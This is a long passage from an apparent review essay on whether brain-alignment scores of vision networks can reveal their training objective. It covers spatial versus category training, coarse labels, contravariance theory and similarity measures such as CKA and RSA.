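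Newer work shows that the training task can be very simple. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, varied only the number of categories, keeping the architecture, photographs and training recipe constant. To make the categories, they passed the ImageNet photographs through a trained network and found the principal components of its activity. Splitting the photographs at the median of the first component gave two classes, adding a split on the second gave four, and a third gave eight. They then trained new networks from scratch to predict these classes.

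A network trained on eight classes matched or exceeded the alignment of one trained on the usual 1,000, both for recordings from macaque IT and for functional MRI from the higher ventral areas of eight people. A label with eight possible values carries at most three bits of information about an image, compared with about ten for a label with 1,000. The coarse labels came from a trained network, so they may have passed on some of what it had learned. Mehta and Bonner got similar results with hand-made labels based on simple distinctions of meaning, which makes that explanation less likely.

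Networks trained on classes derived from raw pixels, however, scored below an untrained network in the higher visual areas. These classes reflected properties such as brightness and contrast. Training on distance, rotation or eight broad categories leads to good scores, but the ties between these objectives don't show that a benchmark gives every trained network the same score.

### Equal scores and similar codes

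Two networks with the same score need not have the same internal code. Xie and colleagues describe two possible explanations for the equal scores of the spatial and category networks. The networks might have learned largely the same code, or they might have learned quite different codes that happen to resemble the brain equally, just as two towns can both be 50 kilometres from a third and still be 100 kilometres apart.

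Two networks with the same benchmark score can still differ greatly from each other if that score is low. Ordinary correlations illustrate this. If two systems each have a correlation of r with a third, their correlation with each other can be anything from 2r² − 1 to 1. For r = 0.9 the lower limit is 0.62, so the two must be fairly similar. For r = 0.4 it is −0.68, so they could be identical, unrelated or strongly negatively correlated. These exact limits don't apply to linear predictivity, because it is not a correlation between two whole representations. But scores near 0.4 are low enough that the networks need to be compared directly to tell whether their codes are similar.

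Xie and colleagues made that comparison with centered kernel alignment (CKA), using ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. ResNet-18 has an initial convolution followed by four stages, usually called layers 1 to 4, each containing several convolutions. Whatever the training task, the networks' representations were very similar through the early and middle layers. They diverged in layer 4, with the rotation networks diverging most. Xie and colleagues also plotted the representations as points, with similar ones close together. The points for different tasks lay in shared clusters until the first block of layer 4.

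Xie told Trafton that in the early layers "essentially you cannot tell these models apart" from their representations. Networks with a high CKA may still differ in some ways that matter, because the measure can be insensitive to small parts of a code. But CKA can distinguish these networks, since it showed a difference in layer 4 despite showing almost none in the early layers. Xie and colleagues attribute part of the similarity to properties that vary in the training images but aren't the training target, and they tested this in further experiments.

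So for these networks the better explanation of the tie is that they share most of their code. The score may also miss the part they don't share. Because the scoring procedure picks the best layer for each brain area, it can pass over the last layers of a distance network if they have become too specialised to predict IT well, and use an earlier layer, where the distance and category networks are still alike. V1 and V2 make up half of the mean, and they probably depend mostly on early layers. The rotation networks fit this account. Their late layers differed most from those of the other networks, yet rotation training gave a mean score of 0.403, between those for distance and translation. (The scores come from ResNet-50 and the CKA comparison from ResNet-18, so this match is only suggestive.)

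Networks can also get equal scores with different codes. Mehta and Bonner found that a network trained on four coarse classes separated those classes in its code, while the same classes overlapped in the network that supplied the labels. To test whether the coarse code was a simplified version of the 1,000-class code, they kept only the leading principal components of each. The two networks' alignment scores should then have converged when only a few components were left, but they did not. Coarse and fine category training produced differently organised codes, and the coarse one aligned equally well or better. Equal benchmark scores can therefore come from similar or different codes, and researchers have to compare the networks with each other to find out which.

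### Where category training does better

Category training has a clearer lead in IT, the area central to the argument about categories, than in the mean over four areas. Xie and colleagues report an IT score of 0.501 for the category network and scores of 0.460 to 0.491 for the spatial networks. The largest gap, 0.041, adds only about 0.010 to the category network's lead in the mean.

An untrained ResNet-50 scores 0.246 in IT, so the spatial networks achieved between 84% and 96% of the category network's improvement over that baseline without any category labels. The category network still ranked highest in the area that matters most, as expected if categorisation shaped IT. The disagreement is over whether its lead of 0.01 to 0.04 is large enough to identify a training objective. The benchmark's time window, which favours category information, may also have widened that lead.

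Xie and colleagues also tested their networks on five benchmarks from other IT recordings, some of which are not public. Category networks did better on two, spatial networks did better on one, and neither did better on the other two. This is very weak evidence for category training, because if the two kinds of training were equally good, category training would still do better on at least two of the three benchmarks that showed a difference half the time.

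The benchmark that the spatial networks won uses data that Bracci and colleagues collected in 2019 with pictures of animals, ordinary objects and objects made to look like animals, such as a mug in the shape of a cow. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* describes how they compared each system with two idealised dissimilarity matrices, one that treats the lookalikes as objects and one that treats them as animals. Two category-trained networks, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, correlated strongly with the matrix that grouped lookalikes with objects and showed no sign of correlation with the other.

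The human ventral stream does the opposite. In *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people looked at such pictures. The first responses to animal lookalikes were very similar to the responses to real animals. Later, weaker signals reflected what the lookalikes actually were.

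Category labels are a plausible reason for the difference. A network that has to label the cow-shaped mug as a mug must learn to discount its resemblance to a cow. A network trained to report distance doesn't need to, so it can represent the mug and the cow similarly. If this is the reason, category training makes a network less like the ventral stream in this respect. But this is only one benchmark with unusual pictures, and the spatial networks could have scored higher for some other reason.

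### The behavioural gap

The category network had a behavioural score of 0.440 and the distance network 0.107, a much larger gap than in any comparison of neural scores between trained networks. A reader who saw only the behavioural results would conclude that category training gives a far better model of human vision.

How the benchmark works is important here. Schrimpf and colleagues describe a test based on 1,472 people, who saw an image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. The images contained objects from 24 categories. A distance network has no output for naming an object, so the benchmark adds one, in these steps:

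1. Take the network's activity for images without detailed behavioural data, and fit a logistic regression that assigns each image to one of the 24 categories.
2. Apply the regression to 240 other images, which gives 24 probabilities for each.
3. Turn these into two-way choices. If a picture of a dog gets a probability of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.2 for "bear", the network's score for dog against bear is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.
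4. Correct for any general tendency to choose one of the objects, as one would with a person who says "dog" too often.
5. Subtract the average for each pair of categories, so that only differences between individual images remain. A network gets no credit for finding bears harder than zebras to tell from dogs.
6. Correlate the result with the same table for people, and adjust for noise in the human data.

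The score thus measures whether a network confuses the same images that people do, but only when the task is to name categories. If the regression finds little category information in a network, most of its mistakes will come from that lack, and there is no reason to expect them on the images that people find hard. The category network learned to make this information easy to read out. The distance network did not, and its late layers may have lost some of the information that earlier layers contained.

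In a fairer test of spatial training, people would judge how far away an object is, or which way it is facing, after an equally brief glimpse. Researchers could then fit a readout for distance or rotation to each network and compare its errors with people's. The category network might do poorly on this test. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 0.333 gap comes from how human-like the networks are and how much comes from how close their training was to the benchmark task.

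But the result still matters, because people recognise objects at a glance and neuroscientists have good reason to think they use the ventral stream to do it. A complete model of the ventral stream should therefore support this behaviour, and the distance network supports it badly. On these results, distance training alone is unlikely to be all that shaped the ventral stream, even though it predicts neural responses almost as well as category training. A mixture of spatial and category tasks could have shaped it, as could other objectives that keep both kinds of information.

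Mehta and Bonner compared networks with about 4.7 million human judgments of which of three pictures was the odd one out, a task that needs no names. Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched the structure of these judgments better than the 1,000-class network did. The coarsely trained networks also outperformed every other model in the comparison, including large ones trained on far more data. A closer match to human behaviour therefore does not necessarily mean that a network has learned finer categories, and the ranking of training objectives can depend on which behaviour a benchmark uses.

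### What a score is worth as evidence

Suppose we have a ResNet-50 trained on the same rendered images, but we don't know what it was trained to report. Its mean alignment score is 0.405. How strongly does this score favour distance training over category training?

A likelihood ratio gives the answer. It divides the probability of getting such a score from a distance network by the probability of getting it from a category network. That requires knowing how much the scores vary between networks trained in the same way from different random starting weights, or seeds. Xie and colleagues plotted this variation as error bars but did not tabulate it, so the example simply assumes a standard deviation of 0.005, with scores following a bell curve around the published values. The likelihood ratio is then

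LR = exp{ [(x − 0.412)² − (x − 0.399)²] / (2 × 0.005²) }

where x is the observed score. For x = 0.405, the squared differences are 0.000049 and 0.000036. Their difference, 0.000013, divided by 0.00005 is 0.26, and exp(0.26) is about 1.3. The score favours distance over category by 1.3 to 1, which is hardly worth having. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would now give distance a probability of 56%.

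The results are similar with more candidate objectives. The next table shows the probability of each of the four objectives after updating from 25% on the same score.

| Objective | Published score | Likelihood, relative to translation | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.399 | 0.49 | 17% |
| Translation | 0.405 | 1.00 | 36% |
| Rotation | 0.403 | 0.92 | 33% |
| Category | 0.412 | 0.38 | 13% |

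The score of 0.405 changes the probabilities of the training objectives only a little and rules none of them out. It does rule out an untrained network, because it is more than 33 standard deviations above the untrained score of 0.238. In these experiments, a neural alignment score generally makes it easy to tell trained networks from untrained ones, but hard to tell apart networks trained on different good objectives.

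The example's score of 0.405 is unfavourable because it lies almost exactly halfway between the values for distance and category. A score of 0.399 would favour distance by 29 to 1, which most people would call strong evidence. But that ratio depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. If it were 0.02 instead of 0.005, the same score would favour distance by only 1.2 to 1.

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) measured standard deviations of 0.001 to 0.006 between seeds in V1 and V2, a range that includes the 0.005 assumed here. That study used small networks, representational similarity analysis and human functional MRI data, so it shows only that the assumption isn't absurd. It also found that in IT the choice of test images created far more uncertainty than the seed did. Scoring all the networks on the same images cancels some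 of that uncertainty, but it returns when researchers want to know whether a ranking would hold for other images.

The calculation also assumes that the unknown network is a ResNet-50. Among ResNet-50s, category training scores higher than distance training. But Xie and colleagues also trained the shallower ResNet-18 on the same images, and the version that learned categories scored 0.397, below the 0.399 of the ResNet-50 that learned distance. For an observed score of 0.399, the odds are 29 to 1 against a category-trained ResNet-50 but less than 1.1 to 1 against a category-trained ResNet-18. Anyone who doesn't know the architecture therefore can't tell from this score whether the network learned categories or distance.

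Even a network's architecture, objective and data together do not determine its score. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes a method that changes a trained network's weights while keeping its function the same. Changing one network's weights this way moved its IT score about as much as switching between architectures did. Scores across seven architectures covered a range of 0.074, which is wider than the largest IT gap between objectives in Xie and colleagues' experiment. The two sets of scores come from different procedures, and ordinary training probably produces much less variation, because the method deliberately pushed networks towards high and low scores. Still, two networks that do the same thing equally well can differ more in their IT scores than a distance network and a category network do.

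Researchers can measure these probabilities for an artificial network by training many copies on each objective and recording how their scores vary. They cannot do this for the brain, because they have no set of ventral streams with known, different objectives. They therefore don't know how often category networks would lead by 0.013 if evolution had shaped the ventral stream for judging distance, so they can't say how strongly that lead favours categorisation as the ventral stream's objective.

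## Why do different objectives lead to similar codes?

A distance network outputs one number and a category network chooses among 117 labels, yet their codes are very similar until the last stage. Xie and colleagues trained both on the same pictures with the same architecture, which might be enough to make their codes similar. Another possible explanation is that a network has to work out many properties of a scene before it can report any one of them. A third is that hard visual tasks may have so few good solutions that different networks end up close to the same one. The evidence for these explanations is uneven, and they lead to different expectations about when codes will converge.

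### Learning more than the target

The rendered images vary in the object's category, position, distance and rotation, but a distance network is trained to estimate only the distance. The other properties are non-target latents for that network. It might learn to discard them, since a kettle and a calculator at the same distance should get the same estimate. Or it might come to represent category in more detail, because it has to estimate distance accurately for many kinds of object.

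Xie and colleagues tested this by changing how much the non-target latents varied during training:

1. They rendered 1.3 million images containing objects from only one category, and another 1.3 million in which the camera pointed straight at the object, so that it always appeared in the centre. The full training set, of the same size, had 117 categories and varied positions.
2. They trained copies of ResNet-18 on the same target with either the full set or a reduced one.
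3. They showed every trained network 2,000 new images in which all the latents varied, and recorded the activity of each layer.
4. They fitted a linear readout from each layer to the non-target latent, using a linear classifier for category and ridge regression for position, and tested it on images left out of the fit.

Some layers have very many units, so the researchers first compressed them to 6,515 random weighted sums of the units' activity. That is enough to preserve the distances between 2,000 images to within roughly 10%.

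More variation in a non-target latent made that latent easier to decode. In networks trained on distance, translation or rotation, category was easier to decode from layers 2, 3 and 4 when the training data included 117 categories instead of one. Varying position likewise made position easier to decode from the intermediate layers of networks trained on distance, rotation or category.

The category networks were an exception in their last two layers, the average-pooling layer and the output layer, where training with varied positions made position harder to decode. Pooling can't explain this difference, because the networks trained on centred objects had the same pooling layer, which removes much of the information about position by averaging each feature over the whole image. A category label stays the same when the object moves, and the networks trained with varied positions apparently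 learned to drop position just before the output.

This fits the earlier comparison between networks, in which codes agreed through the middle layers and diverged near the end. Xie and colleagues checked the link directly with centered kernel alignment (CKA). In layers 3 and 4, spatial networks trained on all 117 categories were more similar to category networks than spatial networks trained on one category were. Results for rotation networks varied too much between random seeds to tell whether the same was true of them. Varying the category also raised the networks' neural alignment scores, while varying position had a smaller effect.

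Because the researchers changed the training images and kept the target and architecture constant, this is good evidence that variation in the images causes some of the convergence. It is less clear what the networks learned from that variation. The full set has 548 object models and the one-category set has about five, so a network trained on one category is tested mostly on unfamiliar shapes. Its category decoding could be worse because it was trained on fewer shapes and surfaces. Testing both kinds of network on categories that neither had seen would help to separate this explanation from others.

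It is also unclear why a spatial task should require category information. Rotation is the easiest to explain, since the angles are relative to each object's standard orientation, and a network has to recognise a kettle to identify its front. Distance may also depend on shape. The engine scaled all objects to the same length along their longer axis, so apparent size is a useful cue to distance, but a calculator looks much smaller from its edge than from above. Translation is harder to explain, because a network could presumably locate an object without identifying it. Yet translation networks also represented category better when categories varied. Xie and colleagues call non-target variation a partial explanation, and mention rendering quality and image statistics as other possible influences.

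### Position and pose in IT

The brain also keeps information that categorisation doesn't seem to need. Hong and colleagues (2016) used linear readouts to recover category, position, size and pose from recordings in macaque V4 and IT. For complex, naturalistic images, every property they measured, including position, was easier to recover from IT than from earlier areas. If the ventral stream gradually discarded everything except identity, position should have been harder to recover from IT.

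IT neurons can tolerate changes in position and still carry information about position. Suppose a neuron fires more for faces than for cars at every position, and fires more for either when it is on the left. Its firing then carries information about where the object is, even though its preference for faces never changes. A readout that combines many such neurons can recover both the object's category and its position.

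The finding helps to explain why spatial and category networks both match IT. A network has to retain several properties of the scene to predict such responses, and the experiments with non-target latents show that training on one property can be enough for it to develop codes for others. The layers used for scoring also fit this explanation, since in ResNet-18 the benchmark usually matched brain areas to layers that came before the spatial networks diverged much from the category networks.

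Hong and colleagues also found that a network model trained on object recognition produced the same pattern as IT, with position and pose becoming more explicit in higher layers. Their result therefore doesn't show that evolution optimised IT for reporting position, since we would expect to find spatial information there under a spatial objective, a category objective, or both.

### What untrained networks already match

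Some of the similarity between networks exists before training starts. Xie and colleagues found that an untrained ResNet-50 reaches 74% of the category-trained network's score in V1, 39% in V2, 66% in V4 and 49% in IT.

A network with random weights still preserves some of the structure in a picture. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters across the whole image, so with random filters it computes random weighted sums of small patches. Like the random compression in the decoding test, these sums tend to preserve which pictures are similar to which. Two untrained networks can therefore resemble each other, and to some extent the brain, because all of them respond to the same pictures.

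The effect is strongest in V1. *Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1* (Leutengger, 2026) compared four learning rules in identical convolutional networks, using functional MRI data from three people who saw 720 images. Under representational similarity analysis (RSA), untrained networks matched V1 as well as networks trained by backpropagation, the standard way of computing weight changes. Three people is a small sample, but the result agrees with the relatively high V1 score of the untrained ResNet-50.

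A good choice of architecture can make networks with random weights match the brain much better. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an evolutionary search that selected the convolutional designs that best matched the brain. The resulting networks had random weights and still scored higher than trained image classifiers, with both regression and RSA. Although the search used brain data to choose the designs, the result shows that a network can score very well without any training objective.

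Architecture and images alone still explain poorly why the spatial and category networks are similar. Training a ResNet-50 on either distance or category roughly doubled its IT score, and the random starting weights don't explain why two different objectives added nearly the same amount. A shared architecture might lead networks with different objectives to learn the same features, but scores of untrained networks can't test this because it is a claim about what happens during training.

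Networks can get similar scores without sharing an architecture or training images. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, the networks that best matched human visual cortex included one trained to predict missing parts of videos, one trained to match pictures with text and one trained to recover the three-dimensional layout of a scene. They also differed in architecture and training data. Their equal scores don't show that they had the same code, however, and a stricter comparison in the same study distinguished between models that had tied.

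### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2024) proposed a more general reason to expect convergence. Many different networks can tell a square from a circle on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 categories. If there are few ways to do a hard task, two systems that do it well are likely to resemble each other, even if one is a brain. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle, because the range of solutions shrinks as the task gets harder.

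They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A can also solve B. By this strict definition, neither distance estimation nor categorisation is harder than the other, since a network can be good at one and bad at the other. The combination of all the spatial and category tasks is harder than any of its parts. If the ventral stream also has to support all of these abilities, networks trained on the combined task should match it better.

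Training on the combined task hardly improved alignment with the brain. The mean alignment score was 0.411 in ResNet-50, 0.001 below category training alone, and 0.404 in ResNet-18, 0.007 above it. Xie and colleagues take the lack of a clear gain as further evidence of a shared code, because if the separate tasks had captured different parts of the brain's activity, combining them should have raised the score. The extra tasks may also have added few constraints, since a network trained on one latent variable already learns much about the others. Mehta and Bonner's results are harder to reconcile with the principle that harder tasks lead to more brain-like codes. Sorting photographs into eight broad classes seems easier than sorting them into 1,000, but it produced an equal or better match to the brain.

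Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned a version of the principle into theorems. They count a unit as used if its nonlinear response affects the next layer on the task's inputs. Let m be the smallest number of used units with which a layer can support a given level of performance, and d the number of units the layer has. If the activity of two networks matches up to a linear transformation in two successive layers, then

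share of units with a one-to-one counterpart ≥ m/d

For example, if the task requires at least 384 units in a layer of 512, at least 75% of the layer's units would have a counterpart in the other network, up to a scaling factor.

They also proved that if two networks have no redundant units and their outputs match up to a linear transformation, their earlier layers must match too, except for an extremely rare set of weights. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. They note that researchers still need to check its assumptions, namely that real networks and brains have little redundancy and that learning doesn't favour the rare exceptions.

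Zippering can explain why networks trained on the same task from different random starts develop similar codes. It doesn't explain the similarity between a distance network and a category network, because their outputs don't match. For them to match, each of the 117 category outputs would have to be a linear function of the estimated distance, which would make them useless for naming objects. The two networks' codes are also similar in the early and middle layers and diverge towards the output, so the similarity can't have spread back from the output. Yamins and Nayebi treat similarity between solutions to different tasks as a separate matter, the subject of the Platonic representation hypothesis, and expect it to be much weaker.

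### Better performance without a better match

The contravariance principle might still explain why trained networks resemble the brain. If so, networks that do a hard task better should generally match the brain better. This holds in the training runs of Xie and colleagues, where performance and mean alignment correlated at 0.96 for category networks and 0.98 for distance networks. These correlations include networks from early in training, when both performance and alignment had plenty of room to improve.

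Among highly accurate networks, the relationship between accuracy and neural prediction reverses. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) compared 135 networks with recordings from IT in two macaques. Each monkey saw 14 natural images, shifted to many positions to map which parts of each image drove the neurons. As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, their predictions of the neurons tended to get worse. A small network with 74.3% accuracy predicted the neurons as well as a much larger one with 84.9%. The same trade-off appeared in three IT datasets on the Brain-Score website, and training without labels did not remove it.

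The maps suggested a reason. Neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and parts of the scene associated with faces, while the units that best fitted these neurons in the most accurate networks often responded to the background. Because backgrounds can help identify an object in a photograph, a network can improve its accuracy by using features that matter less to IT.

Linsley and colleagues then retrained six architectures with an extra loss term that penalised a network when the parts of an image that most affected its answer differed from the parts people had marked as important in an online game. All six were still trained to name photographs, and as a group they predicted the neurons significantly better than the best of the other networks in all three sets of recordings. The architectures could therefore match the neurons better than they did after ordinary training on ImageNet.

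A defender of contravariance could reasonably say that the human maps are a further constraint, and that adding it left fewer solutions, closer to the brain. But ImageNet accuracy is also a constraint, and tightening it had the opposite effect. The principle is therefore less useful for prediction, because we also need to know whether the brain is under the same constraint. A defender could also say that the most accurate networks are very large and may have many redundant units, which would put them outside the theorems. But Yamins and Nayebi argue that modern networks may use a moderate or high share of the units in each layer, since making networks larger still improves their performance. If they are right, this second defence is weaker.

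The new recordings cover only 28 images and 95 neurons, from regions chosen for their responses to faces. The Brain-Score data make the trend more convincing, though here too the networks differ in many ways besides accuracy. At the least, higher accuracy on a demanding task doesn't guarantee a closer match to the brain.

### When networks diverge

Networks with the same architecture and training images can still learn quite different codes. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made images from every combination of ten simple shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They chose training images in which the three features were uncorrelated, and trained copies of AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify them by shape, texture or colour, with seven classes in each case.

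They then tried to decode colour, shape and texture from the upper layers. All three were decodable above chance before training. Training made the target feature easier to decode, unless decoding accuracy was already at its maximum. The other two features could still be decoded, but less easily than in an untrained network. For example, a network trained on colour lost some of the information about shape that its random weights had preserved.

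Hermann and Lampinen also compared the networks' codes using RSA. Networks trained on the same feature were much more alike than networks trained on different features, which were less similar to each other than to untrained networks. Pairs of shape networks had an average similarity of 0.62, about the same as pairs of untrained networks, and pairs of texture networks averaged 0.41.

Texture was the harder feature to learn, but networks trained on it developed less similar codes, so harder tasks don't always lead to more consistent codes. In a separate experiment with strings of ones and zeros, networks that had to combine inputs nonlinearly also developed more varied codes than networks that could use a simple weighted sum. A task can be difficult to learn and still have many solutions, and these tasks may not be harder by Cao and Yamins's definition, since a network that recognises textures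 needn't recognise shapes. Yamins and Nayebi also cite an experiment with recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, where harder tasks did make the learned dynamics more similar.

The experiments of Hermann and Lampinen differ in several ways from those that found convergence:

| | Xie and colleagues | Hermann and Lampinen |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1.3 million rendered objects in scenes | 3,430 simple shapes |
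| Training targets | Distance, translation, rotation, category | Shape, texture, colour |
| Layers compared | Early to late | Upper layers only |
| Similarity measure | CKA | RSA |
| Comparison for decoding | Mainly networks trained with less variation | Untrained networks |

The choice of layers accounts for part of the disagreement. Category networks in the rendered-image experiments also lost position information near the output, and the early layers of the shape, texture and colour networks might have been similar, but no one compared them. The different comparison for decoding matters less, because Xie and colleagues also tested untrained networks and could usually decode category much more easily from their spatial networks than from the untrained ones.

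The relation between the tasks probably matters too. In the simple images, a small patch of an object is enough to show its colour, and the features are combined at random, so information about shape doesn't help. In the rendered scenes, a network may need to use an object's shape and pose to estimate its distance. Tasks that require the same intermediate information should therefore lead to more similar codes than tasks that networks can solve from separate cues. This explanation may not be enough, though, because the translation networks learned about category without an obvious need for it. A large and varied training set may also encourage general-purpose features, while a network trained on only 3,430 images can succeed with a few narrow ones.

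The two studies differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference is most important. Training networks on a few thousand of the rendered images, or on a million of the simple ones, would separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of how the tasks are related. For now, convergence seems most likely in the early and middle layers of networks trained on varied scenes, where similarity is a poor guide to the objective. In the upper layers that Hermann and Lampinen studied, similarity depended much more on the training task than on the architecture or the layer.

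## Can the same code serve different functions?

Xie and colleagues found similar codes in networks trained on different tasks, while Hermann and Lampinen found different ones. Both groups measured what particular networks happened to learn, which is a separate question from how tightly a network's function (the output it gives for each input) constrains its code. If every function needed its own code, we could infer the function from the code with a good enough similarity measure. A network with only two inputs is enough to show that this inference can fail.

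### A network with two inputs

Suppose that two numbers describe each picture. Position p is −1 for an object on the left and +1 for one on the right, and category c is −1 for a face and +1 for a car. A first layer with weights W₁ turns these inputs into the activity h of two hidden units, and a readout with weights W₂ turns that activity into a single output:

h = W₁x and output = W₂h, where x = (p, c)

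Let W₁ be the identity matrix, which copies each input to its own hidden unit, so that h = (p, c). With the readout [1, 0], the network outputs 1 × p + 0 × c = p, the position. With the readout [0, 1], it outputs c, the category. The two networks do different jobs, but their hidden activity is identical for every picture, so RSA, CKA and linear predictivity all give them a perfect similarity score. A better measure of hidden activity couldn't distinguish them either.

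The code can also change while the function stays the same. In the position network, let the first layer multiply the category input by k, so that h = (p, kc). The readout ignores the second unit, so the output is still p. But the distances between pictures, which make up the RDM, depend on k:

| Pair of pictures | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same category, different positions | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
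| Same position, different categories | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Different in both | 2.8 | 6.3 | 2.0 |

All three networks report position perfectly. Across the six pairs of pictures, the RDM of the k = 3 network has a Pearson correlation of 0.998 with that of a category network whose code leaves out position, so that h = (0, c). The correlation between the RDMs of the k = 3 and k = 0 networks, which have the same function, is −0.44. RSA therefore groups the k = 3 network with a category network rather than with another position network.

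Linear predictivity handles the change from k = 1 to k = 3 better, because a regression can undo the scaling. When k = 0, it fails in one direction, because no weighting of a code that contains only position can predict a unit that responds to category, even though both networks output position.

### All the optimal weights

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general case for linear networks with one hidden layer. Such a network reaches the lowest possible squared error on its training data whenever

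W₂W₁Σxx = Σyx

Here Σxx contains the average products of the inputs with one another, and Σyx contains the average products of the targets with the inputs. The condition constrains only the product W₂W₁. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and the readout W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves that product unchanged for any invertible matrix Q. In the two-input example, Q is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and k.

The weights can vary in more ways than this. The case k = 0 is an example, because a matrix that deletes an input has no inverse. To describe all the possible variation, Braun and colleagues divide the input directions into three groups: those that matter for the task, those that vary in the training data but don't matter for it, and those that never vary in the training data. The first layer can pass irrelevant directions into the hidden layer in almost any way, as long as the readout can cancel them. The optimal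 weights form a continuous set, so a network can move through it in small steps, changing its code at each one, without changing its output on the training data.

Braun and colleagues distinguish four types of solution. All reach the same lowest training error, and three also minimise something else. The last column describes the similarity matrix, which lists the inner product of the hidden activity for each pair of training inputs. This matrix determines the RDM, because the squared distance between the hidden activity for two inputs is the sum of their diagonal entries minus twice the entry for the pair.

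| Type of solution | What it also minimises | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Nearly arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map W₂W₁ | Nearly arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden activity and the readout weights | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | Size of all the weights | Fixed by the training data |

"Size" here means the sum of squared entries. In the two minimum-norm types, the activity can still rotate, so individual units may look quite different from one network to the next, but the similarity matrix stays the same. Braun and colleagues call a code task-specific if the training data fully determine its similarity matrix, and task-agnostic if the matrix also depends on the network's particular first-layer weights. Among the position networks above, k = 0 gives a task-specific code, while k = 1 and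 k = 3 give task-agnostic ones.

Braun and colleagues demonstrated the difference with 16 items from a hierarchy. A pea, for example, is a living thing, a plant and a vegetable. The network received a random vector for each item and had to output which of the hierarchy's 31 nodes the item belonged to. Among the general linear solutions, they found one whose hidden activity traced the outline of an elephant. Its similarity matrix was highly structured, but the structure was unrelated to the hierarchy. In the minimum-representation-norm solution, the matrix reflected the hierarchy, and more closely related items had more similar codes. In the minimum-weight-norm solution, the hierarchy was mixed with the accidental similarities among the random input vectors. The two task-specific codes therefore differed, although both networks solved the task perfectly.

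### What the measures tracked

Braun and colleagues then simulated the effect on standard comparisons. They made up small regression tasks with six inputs, two outputs and four training examples. They took networks with 16 hidden units on random walks of 100 steps through the solutions of one type and compared pairs of networks along the way. Some pairs computed the same function and others different ones.

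Linear predictivity was only slightly higher on average for pairs of networks with the same function, and the type of solution mattered much more. When the functions differed, least-squares networks still predicted other networks' activity best, followed by minimum-representation-norm networks and then minimum-weight-norm ones. When the functions were the same, the worst predictions came from using a task-specific code to predict a task-agnostic one. These predictions were poor because a linear regression can't produce more dimensions than it is given. In these simulations, a task-specific code for two outputs has at most two dimensions, whereas a task-agnostic code can have four because it also carries irrelevant information.

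The small scale exaggerates part of this result. The R² values measure fit on the same four examples used to fit the mapping, which favours codes with more dimensions. Testing on held-out images, as Brain-Score does, removes that advantage, but it doesn't help a two-dimensional code predict a four-dimensional one. A network could therefore still score badly against a brain area with the same function if the area carried extra information. Braun and colleagues present the simulations as illustrations and say that the exact outcomes depend on the task and settings.

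With RSA, by contrast, the correlation between RDMs rose and fell unpredictably during the walk whenever a comparison involved a task-agnostic network, whether or not the two functions matched. Between task-specific networks, the correlation stayed constant because the type of solution fixed the similarity matrix. It was perfect when the two networks had the same function and the same type of solution, but imperfect when a minimum-weight-norm network was compared with a minimum-representation-norm network, even if they computed the same function. RSA therefore tracked function only between task-specific networks of the same type.

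Neuroscientists have found that neurons' responses to a stimulus can drift over time while perception and behaviour seem stable. Similarly, in the simulations, a linear decoder fitted to a network's code at the start of a walk soon failed, even though the network's output remained correct. A brain recording may therefore capture one of many codes that would have served the animal equally well.

### Elephants in a digit classifier

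Real vision networks are nonlinear, and nobody has fully described all the optimal weights even for those with one hidden layer. Braun and colleagues therefore tested whether particular nonlinear networks have a similar freedom. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The units were rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. At first the network's activity was similar for images of the same digit.

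They then took 1,024 training images and arranged the layer's activity as a grid, with one value for each unit's response to each image. They optimised the weights until the grid looked like a picture of two elephants, while keeping the label the network gave to every training image the same. Someone analysing that layer would therefore find a pattern unrelated to the network's task of classifying digits.

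The constraint protected the predicted labels on the training images. It did not protect the exact outputs, or the labels the network would give to new images, so the function did change somewhat. But Braun and colleagues also changed codes without altering the output for any possible input. One can do this in several ways:

- Multiply a ReLU's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.
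- Replace a unit with two copies, each with half the outgoing weight.
- Add units whose outgoing weights are zero.

Changes of this kind were enough to give the digit network a task-agnostic similarity matrix.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, showed that a network's code can be made to resemble that of a network with a different function, without changing its output. If networks A and B have the same kind of ReLU units but compute different functions, one can copy A's hidden units into B with outgoing weights of zero and scale up their activity. B's output stays the same, but the copied units come to dominate its code, and the correlation between the two networks' similarity matrices approaches 1. The team applied the same idea to small networks that solve XOR, which means reporting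 whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They built networks with identical functions and nearly uncorrelated matrices, and networks with different functions and highly correlated ones.

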